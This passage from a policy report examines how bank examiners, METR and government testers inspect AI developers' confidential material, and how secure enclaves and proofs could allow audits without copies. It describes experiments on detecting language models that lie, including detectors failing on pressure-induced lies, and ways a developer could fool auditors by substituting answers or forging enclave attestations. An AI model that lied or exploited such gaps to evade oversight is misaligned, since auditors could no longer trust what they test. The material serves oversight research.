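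Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association still welcomed the statement, praising the agencies for exploring ways to keep information on banks' own systems whenever possible (ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026)). Lofchie suggests in *Bank Regulators Set Coordinated Approach to Handling Sensitive Information Requested During Examinations* that regulators may be more vulnerable than private companies because they have less to fear from lawsuits, enforcement or damage to their reputation. Several agencies that auditors examined left known weaknesses unfixed for years, which fits this suggestion, though shortages of staff and money could also explain the delays.

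### The trade groups' framework

Later in July 2026, nine financial trade associations published their own recommendations in SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). The paper describes three ways banks already share sensitive information.

With direct transfer, the bank uploads a document to the regulator's portal, emails it or hands over a paper copy. With firm-controlled access, examiners read the document in an application the bank runs, over a shared screen, or on the bank's devices at its premises. In an oral briefing, bank staff explain the matter and hand over nothing in writing. The associations prefer firm-controlled access for most sensitive material because it creates no extra copy. They acknowledge that notes of a briefing need the same care as documents.

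They also recommend ways to reduce what a thief could learn from the material banks do share. Banks can redact names and internal network addresses, or replace a full data set with a sample, an excerpt or a summary. They can send a screenshot instead of an editable or searchable file. Before a direct transfer, the bank and the regulator should agree in writing where the data will be, who can open it, how long the regulator will keep it and how it will delete or return it. If they can't set a deletion date yet, they should set dates to reconsider the question.

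These written terms would be the easiest part for AI developers to copy. Article 78 of the AI Act sets no deadline for deletion, so a developer could propose one when it sends a document. Officials who wanted to keep the document longer would then have to explain why.

The associations' list of sensitive internal material includes AI governance documents, models, data sources and records of how a bank checked that a model works. The associations recommend firm-controlled access for most of this material and don't count it among the items they would withhold. Banks already use many AI models, so their supervisors may gain experience earlier than most AI authorities in inspecting such records without copying them.

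The recommendations are based on a survey and a series of discussions with financial institutions and other stakeholders. The associations don't give the number of institutions that answered, the response rate or the questions. The survey shows that some banks already offer only on-site review of security documents and that some decline to provide them at all, but without numbers, readers can't tell how common either practice is. A survey of banks also can't establish whether firm-controlled access prevents thefts or whether examiners find as many problems when they use it.

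### What examiners could lose

The associations represent the companies that examiners inspect, and some of their proposals would protect banks from their supervisors as well as from hackers. They say banks should not share their most sensitive security material, including penetration test results, detailed network diagrams and the locations of data centres. An appendix limits this to material that would pose significant operational risks if exploited, but a bank could say that about almost any unfixed flaw. The associations also want banks to withhold plans for replacing senior managers and anything covered by lawyer-client privilege.

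Network diagrams, penetration test results and succession plans are also among the agencies' own examples of highly sensitive information. The associations want to withhold such documents because they are sensitive, whereas the agencies see that as a reason to read them more carefully. The agencies have the better argument. A list of unfixed flaws describes how to break into the bank, which makes it dangerous to leak but is also why an examiner needs to see it. Similarly, if an AI developer could withhold the results of its dangerous-ability tests that would do the most harm if stolen, its regulator would see only the harmless ones.

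SIFMA's press release *For Examiner Eyes Only* argues that fine detail is often irrelevant to examiners, and that they should concentrate on material risks such as changes in interest rates. That is sometimes true, and an examiner rarely needs every network address. But a summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a penetration test finds 40 flaws and the bank fixes 37. The bank could truthfully report that it fixed more than 90% of them, even if the remaining three let an intruder take over the whole network. The examiner needs the details of at least those three.

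Firm-controlled access avoids this problem if the bank shows examiners everything, but it gives the bank other advantages. The associations want the bank's applications to record what examiners view. Like the logs that the European Commission may order developers to switch off, these records would help catch intruders but also reveal where an investigation is heading. Examiners could disguise their interest by opening whole folders instead of single files, though this would take some time.

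A dishonest bank could also change a document between two visits. An examiner can detect this by keeping a cryptographic commitment to the original, but the commitment won't reveal changes made before the first visit. Deliberate delay is harder to prove, because the bank can blame its security checks, and sometimes they will be the real cause. If the bank takes two working days to open each file, an examiner who needs five documents, each of which leads to the next, loses two weeks. A supervisor should therefore agree on a maximum waiting time at the start and treat repeated delays as a finding in themselves.

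Comparing companies also becomes harder if each bank keeps its own documents behind its own login. Federal Reserve officials gave such comparison as one reason for broad access to examination files. The SEC's audit trail used codes that kept comparison possible while the names stayed with the brokers. AI authorities might similarly collect a few standard facts from each developer, such as whether it requires two people to approve access to model weights, and leave the full descriptions with the developers. They would still need to protect the answers they collected.

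As the associations point out, examiners used to inspect banks' books on site, so supervision without copies is not new. But a bank could not easily alter a bound paper ledger without leaving traces, or record which pages an examiner had looked at. Both are easier with electronic records, so a modern version of on-site inspection needs additional safeguards.

The most important safeguard in the joint statement is that examiners decide on the method and may still take a copy. An AI authority that adopted firm-controlled access without keeping that power would depend on the developer's goodwill, most of all when the developer had something to hide.

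### One validation record, three methods

An example with invented figures shows how much the method matters. A bank uses an AI model to predict which borrowers will default. Before launch, a separate team at the bank validated the model. The record consists of a 180-page report, a list of problems and repairs, and test results for 50,000 past loans. The team correctly reported that the predictions were accurate overall. But for the 2,000 self-employed borrowers, the model predicted a 5% default rate, and the actual rate was 8%. The report doesn't include this, and the examiner doesn't yet know it.

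In a direct transfer, the bank uploads everything to the regulator's portal. The examiner recalculates the results for different groups of borrowers and finds 160 defaults among the self-employed where the model predicted 100, a gap far too large to be chance. She can compare the record with other banks' records, and this bank can't alter her copy. But anyone who breaks into the portal gets the report and the financial details of 50,000 people.

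The bank could remove the borrowers' names, which the examiner doesn't need. It might also offer a random sample of 1,000 loans, but only about 40 of those would be to self-employed borrowers. The model would predict two defaults among them, and there would have been about three. One extra default is too few to reveal the fault, even if the bank chose the sample honestly, so the examiner should decide which loans to examine. If she asked for all 2,000 loans to the self-employed, she would find the fault and see the records of 4% of the borrowers.

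**Firm-controlled access.** The examiner works on the bank's computer. If the bank lets her run her own calculations, she finds the same 60 extra defaults and needs to take away only a short table of totals. If it offers only a viewer that displays pages, she can read the claim that the model is accurate but can't check it. On a shared screen, a bank employee has to open each file she names, which is even slower.

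The bank's staff will be able to see from its log that she spent the afternoon on self-employed borrowers. By the next morning, they could have prepared an explanation or added a paragraph about the problem to the report. To guard against a changed report, she can record a commitment to the report and the test file before she starts. Under the joint statement, she could also ask her superiors to approve taking the relevant pages for the record.

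In an oral briefing, the head of the validation team tells the examiner why the team chose its tests and what worried it. The examiner can ask questions that the report doesn't answer, such as whether anyone argued against the launch. She will hear about the self-employed only if somebody mentions them or she asks. If the bank later disputes what its staff told her, she has only her notes. Anyone who stole those notes might learn the model's main weakness from a single page.

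A briefing is therefore most useful at the beginning, to help her decide which files to open. She could then do the calculations on the bank's computer and leave with the table of totals, the few pages that support her finding, and the commitments to the full files. Her agency would have enough evidence to challenge the bank without holding borrowers' details that a thief could steal. If the bank refuses to let her do the calculations, she should ask for the data.

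## How outside evaluators handle AI developers' confidential information

AI developers began admitting outside evaluators only a few years ago, long after banks had become used to on-site examiners. The AI evaluators work for governments, charities or consulting firms, and nearly all need the developer's consent. Their work is the closest existing equivalent to an inspection by an AI regulator.

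### The British and American government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test leading models under voluntary agreements. CAISI, then under a different name, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the two bodies several versions of its models, including some without safeguards, along with descriptions of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. OpenAI said the same month that it had given the British institute versions of its models that don't refuse dangerous requests, and that the institute had sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

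Neither company mentioned handing over model weights. Testers can do this kind of work through accounts on the developer's systems, so the institutes probably didn't need a copy. The institutes would still have kept their questions, the models' answers and their reports on weaknesses.

Both governments have published far less about how they protect this material. In its job advertisements, the British institute requires at least the basic security check for civil servants and strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check. It said in 2024 that it publishes only some findings and keeps its test methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. CAISI's staff are federal employees, who commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation. Neither body appears to have published where it stores developers' documents, how many people can open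 them or when it deletes them. Developers may know these details from their contracts, but authorities elsewhere can't read those contracts and so can't copy their terms.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six evaluators received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. It compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks.

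From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared the private version of its August report on the risks of its models.

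The evaluators had Anthropic's laptops and tools, so they could study the data without moving it to METR's systems. This firm-controlled access let them see much more than they could have by reading selected documents on a shared screen. It is unclear from the public accounts whether METR took notes away or whether Anthropic recorded which files the evaluators opened. A company can easily monitor its own laptops, so an evaluator who drafts criticism of the company on one can't be sure its administrators won't read it.

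METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. METR thought it plausible that they had, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

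### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

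The terms Anthropic announced in October gave it a narrower right to redact. The company can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The assessment had begun two months before the announcement, which might explain why Anthropic had a broader right to redact it.

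METR's formal position was weaker in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Earlier that year, METR had examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. The most likely reason for the heavy redactions in November is that METR had seen more confidential information. As evaluators get deeper access, more of their reasoning depends on facts the developer wants to keep secret.

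Readers then have to trust a conclusion whose basis they can't inspect. On one measure, Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. A statistician who finds 1.4 more convincing can't check the redacted evidence to see why METR settled on a figure nearer two.

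Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A second evaluator could instead read the full version at Anthropic's offices and tell the committee whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic and could do this without creating another copy.

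METR's access was still useful to the public, who would otherwise have seen only the more confident of Anthropic's two statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it considered it plausible that the overall effect did exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

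### How METR protects what it holds

METR also tests developers' unreleased models from its own systems, so it has to secure those systems. METR (2026) describes its defences as of February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and puts the level in the name of each document and chat channel. It gives each unreleased model it can access an animal codename, and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees go through background and reference checks and practise deflecting awkward questions. METR warns them that a calendar entry on a meeting-room display can reveal a secret, and that denying that METR has access to one model can reveal that it has access to another.

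METR staff can log in to most services only from approved devices and with a form of authentication that resists fake login pages. Software collects the logs, checks them for unusual behaviour, and escalates any alert not resolved within 12 hours. METR's description gives no schedule for deleting developers' information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from February 2026, drew partly on non-public evidence that METR had received in other collaborations. This made the review better informed, but a regulator bound by data minimisation would need a legal basis for reusing a file in this way.

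METR also had a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an accounting firm assesses the design of an organisation's security controls on a given date. For a Type II report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over several months. The difference mattered the following month, when attackers exploited a mistake at METR.

According to a later post by METR (2026), a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March. The researcher had used AI to write the program that controlled the agents, and a flaw in that program silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that programs use to reach a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of a developer's models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so this was their commercial value and not a direct financial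 loss (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*). METR didn't notice sooner because its ordinary tests also use models heavily, and the key had no spending limit.

The key gave access only to public models, because the researcher wasn't authorized to use anything more sensitive. Restricting access by project therefore worked, even though the researcher had bypassed METR's own infrastructure.

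A more serious near-miss followed in May. METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to unreleased models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent fake emails to staff and used AI agents to search for flaws. During the same period, a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts let visitors query unpublished results. The database behind the site was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included some sensitive data.

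METR took the website down while it investigated the attack, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. It has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and made its passwords and keys expire sooner.

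The mixed-up database is the more useful warning for regulators because METR's careful classification system failed for data that somebody had put in the wrong place. An authority could guard against this by having software search its less protected systems for codenames and document markings that belong only in the protected ones.

### Who checks the checkers

METR hired a security company, Calif, to verify its account of the March theft and to attack its systems after the May campaign. That is good practice, but METR chose and pays the company, and no public body inspects evaluators' security. AI developers also read METR's post before publication and got some minor wording changes.

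A break-in at METR could affect many organisations at once. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, lists the AI Security Institute as a partner, and says it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Larger firms are not necessarily safer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that no standards for such work exist yet. In 2021 an intruder stole proprietary information from Accenture and published some of it.

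Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme for accrediting AI auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. Such a body could set minimum rules for storing and deleting developers' secrets and withdraw accreditation from firms that broke them. It would also hold secrets of its own, such as its inspection plans. In 2019 the SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which of its audits the accounting board planned to inspect.

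### Proposals for safer access

Most of what Brundage and colleagues propose is not yet routine, apart from having a few members of an audit team read material on site. They suggest that AI tools could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. Auditors would have to test such a tool on documents whose contents they already knew, because a tool set up by the company could leave out the worst passages. Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two are not yet feasible. Some of the contributors work for METR and other evaluators, so they have practical experience but also an interest in a larger market for audits.

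When one auditor lacks the necessary expertise, the paper recommends using subcontractors or a consortium. Dividing an audit can help or harm security, depending on how much of the confidential file each auditor holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four auditors has a 2% chance of a breach in a year and that the breaches are independent. If all four hold the complete file, the chance that a thief gets it is about 8%, compared with 2% for a single auditor. If each holds a different quarter, the chance of losing something is still about 8%, but no single breach exposes more than a quarter of the file.

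Dividing a developer's confidential files among several auditors makes it harder to combine their findings. METR reached its conclusion by comparing test scores with computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and four auditors who each saw only one of these would have struggled to do the same. The lead auditor could combine short summaries on the developer's premises while the underlying files stay divided.

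Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss auditors who report to the developer's own board. They observe that access to technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. Their paper covers three ways to manage that risk, all of which a regulator could also use:

- **Tiered access** limits each auditor to the kinds of information that her task requires. The paper distinguishes company policies and organisation charts, internal reports and descriptions of controls, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as code and logs. An authority shouldn't assume that these are in order of sensitivity, because notes of an interview with a whistleblower may need more protection than a page of code.
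- A **clean room** is a closed computing environment in which auditors analyse material and take out only approved results. The approval is the weak point. If the developer's staff check everything that leaves, they learn the findings early and can dispute each one, so a neutral person would do the job better.
- **Timed and rate-limited sessions** restrict when an account works and how much it can retrieve. METR's work at Anthropic spanned 79 days. If the evaluators' accounts had worked for only eight hours on each weekday, they would have been open for about a quarter of that time. An intruder with a stolen password would have had to work while the real user was likely to notice.

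These proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests them against an attacker.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Demand for auditors is about to grow. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then they must also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, and by 31 January they must have minimum standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

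None of these commitments covers the auditors' own security. The companies may set strict terms in their contracts, and have good reason to, since their own secrets are at stake. But an auditor hired in a hurry may begin work before anyone has tested its defences. A developer could more easily meet its first deadline safely if it let the auditor start work on the developer's premises and transferred no files until a security review was complete.

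The table compares the main arrangements. "Not disclosed" means that no public document appears to give the answer.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Work on Anthropic's equipment; whether METR kept notes or copies is not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Location of work | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic's offices | Not disclosed |
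| Staff vetting | At least the basic civil service check | Federal background checks; level not disclosed | METR's own background checks; any by Anthropic not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Logging | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | METR logs its own systems; Anthropic's practice not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Deletion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Right to publish | Selected findings, without sensitive details | Some evaluations; contract terms not disclosed | Yes, after Anthropic's redactions | Not disclosed |

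Deletion is the emptiest row, although developers could publish a retention period without helping a thief.

### Access that depends on consent

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are good evidence that outsiders can work inside a developer, study its internal data and reach a conclusion the company might not have chosen, without copying its files in bulk. They are much weaker evidence about a company that doesn't want to be examined, because Anthropic invited METR and encouraged its employees to be open. A reluctant developer could provide the same laptops and offices but leave important folders off the shared drive and send a lawyer to each of the 15 interviews, and the evaluators might not know what they had missed.

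Governments can examine some models without the developer's help. CAISI has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running their published weights itself. But published weights don't come with incident reports, internal messages or information about the company's physical security.

The AI Office can compel access by law, but it would still need the developer's staff to find and explain documents. It could agree on practical terms with each developer before any dispute arises, including who supplies the laptops and who reads the logs.

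## Technical tests of inspecting a model without holding a copy

METR's evaluators could study Anthropic's data in depth because the company trusted them with laptops and internal tools. Engineers are trying to reduce the need for such trust with hardware and mathematical methods that let an auditor test a model without receiving a copy. Some of these methods also hide the test from the developer. An authority first has to know how much access its auditors need, because they can answer some questions with an ordinary account.

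### How much access an audit needs

In experiments published on 25 November in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model's inner workings an auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask, and the size of the program that analysed the answers. The models process information through a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. With the least access, the auditor saw only the final answer. Greater access added the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the numbers inside the layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

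Fairness audits needed little access. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and had the auditor estimate how much each model's average prediction differed between two groups. With a large enough analysis program, asking up to 100 questions instead of four reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference between the groups is calculated from the model's answers, so an auditor with enough answers can estimate it without seeing inside the model.

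Catching a dishonest developer took much more access. In this task, the developer sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input. The researchers measured how often the auditor rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. An auditor who saw only final answers scored about 0.50, however many questions it asked. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing the layers added about 0.11 in total. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, although the best combinations of resources did better.

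The last task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (learned numbers). Most of the improvement from seeing inside the model came from one layer, the one nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.90 on average without access to any layer and 0.98 with access to that one. With that layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

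These high scores apply only to the kind of lie the auditor had trained the detector on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by changing their answers under pressure, the detector did no better than guessing for two of the models. An authority that bought such a detector because of its laboratory score could miss the most important lies.

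The study was a simulation in which the researchers already knew the right answers, and the models in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny. Better analysis methods might also achieve more with the same access. But the results support matching access to the purpose of the audit. An authority checking for discrimination could ask to put more questions to the model, while one that suspects substituted answers has a good reason to ask for access to its layers.

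An authority can inspect a layer without holding the model's weights. For each reply, the researchers condensed a layer into 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, the data for 3,000 replies would take up about 3 megabytes, whereas the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A thief couldn't run the model from the smaller file. But if the developer calculates the numbers on its own machines, the authority needs some assurance that they came from the right model.

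### A protected area for the model and the test

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can provide some of that assurance. It is a protected area of a processor, and the processor encrypts everything that a program keeps in memory there. Even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses an enclave to audit AI models. It works as follows:

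1. The machine starts an enclave containing a program that both sides can inspect. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program at all. It signs the hash with a secret key held in the hardware. This signed statement is the attestation.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they inspected. If the two match, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
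3. The program decrypts the model and the test, runs the test in an isolated compartment and calculates one overall result.
4. The processor signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The record goes into a public log, and the model and the test stay secret.

If the developer runs its public service in an enclave, customers can check after the audit that the model answering them has the same hash as the audited one. The developer then can't pass the audit with a cautious model and sell a different one. The authority needs to store only the result and the signed record, neither of which would help a thief run the model.

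The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta. They used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam-style knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, without the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. To fit the model into the enclave, they stored its weights less precisely. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

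| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The researchers expect an enclave with a GPU to cost as little as five times normal use, but they didn't build one.

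The loss of precision matters more to a regulator than the cost. The compressed model answered fewer exam questions correctly, so testing it for dangerous knowledge might understate what the full model can do. The prototype can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Attestation also has limits that better hardware wouldn't remove. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. An applicant could then verify that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application, but the attestation wouldn't establish that the score was fair. Similarly, an AI authority could prove that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model, but it would still have to show that the test was good.

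### Trials with government evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested a secure enclave with Anthropic in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the trial on Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. The institute supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions.

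The two sides took 28 minutes to agree on the test, approve the code and get the result, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. The trial showed that a government body and a developer could agree on such a procedure, but not that either would trust the enclave with a real secret.

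In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests of a commercial Google model with secret weights in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, identify the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the replies.

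An enclave keeps secrets only if the program inside it doesn't leak them, so each side normally wants to read the other's code. But that code may itself be a trade secret, so the designers let a developer black out parts of it if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. In the Gemini trial, Google would have had to rewrite too much of its code to meet this condition, so AVERI accepted that some code was neither inspected nor automatically checked.

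AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. People normally trust an enclave in the cloud because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to read its contents. Here the enclave ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't rebuild all the system software to confirm that it matched the published code. A regulator investigating Google would want an enclave outside Google's cloud, but Google might hesitate to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

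AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's replies and assessed them directly, so they held its answers to questions about weapons even though the enclave meant they did not need to hold its weights. An authority that worked this way would still have to store such answers securely, or have a program in the enclave assess them.

Larger models are a further obstacle. The Gemini trial used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of them, even at one byte per parameter. The researchers say their next step is enclaves that span many machines. They didn't measure the extra computing time, but they cite a figure of less than 5% from Nvidia, the GPU's maker. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, which could lead to voluntary standards and reduce that work.

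### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the kinds of enclave that both trials used, though nobody has reported an attack on the trials themselves. The table lists attacks published since September 2025. The hypervisor is the software that runs several separate virtual machines on one server.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
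| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Brief physical access to the server | Memory protection on Intel and AMD processors | Intel treats such attacks as out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to the server | Secrecy of keys, including some that sign attestations | AMD plans no fix; both makers treat it as out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host server | Integrity of programs in AMD enclaves | AMD microcode patch |
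| Diversion attacks, July 2026 | A compromised machine and a way to redirect the connection | Certainty about which machine receives the data | A standards group is adding formal verification |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Certainty that the processor is reading current data | Both makers had already excluded similar physical attacks |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of data in AMD enclaves | AMD microcode; platform firmware for server makers planned for November |
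| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation in AMD enclaves | AMD firmware; platform firmware for server makers planned for December |

The physical attacks are cheap. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says maintenance staff could carry out that attack without leaving a trace, using a device that costs less than €50. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop also relies on a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory and costs under $200.

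TEE.fail is more serious for audits because it can expose the keys used for attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted these keys even from fully updated machines and could use them to undermine the protection of Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company's enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position.

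That position makes sense for a company that rents computers in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about other customers. It is much less reassuring to a regulator if the developer owns the machine. The developer's engineers can open the server, and with a stolen key they could produce a valid signature for a test that never took place.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026), from XCA, a research project on AMD's enclaves, explains that whoever controls the host's software can read and change the enclave's memory or forge its attestation. XCA also describes an earlier attack, BreakFAST, which forged attestations every time the researchers tried it. AMD can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope, because its enclaves are supposed to protect data from the host's software. The same applies to StackWarp, which the German research centre CISPA demonstrated on five generations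 of AMD processors.

The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* dates AMD's own fixes for Mior and Skyfall to 12 August. Customers get the complete update from the maker of their server, so they may wait months longer. An auditor can refuse to send a test to a machine whose attestation shows outdated firmware, but that only protects against flaws that have already been fixed.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that diversion attacks can make a client send its data to a compromised machine even after it has verified a different, genuine enclave. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

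An authority can reduce these risks by putting the enclave in a data centre that neither side controls, monitoring who opens the server, and shutting the enclave down as soon as the test ends. The authority would then depend on guards and contracts as well as on mathematics. The remaining risk of a leak might be acceptable for a set of test questions, but a developer could reasonably refuse to accept it for the weights of a leading model.

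### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about the model. The proof doesn't rely on a secret key inside a chip, so nobody could forge it using the attacks in the table.

The developer gives the authority a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a short code that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on an agreed question and generates a proof that weights matching the commitment produced the answer. The authority checks the proof with a small program, without seeing the weights.

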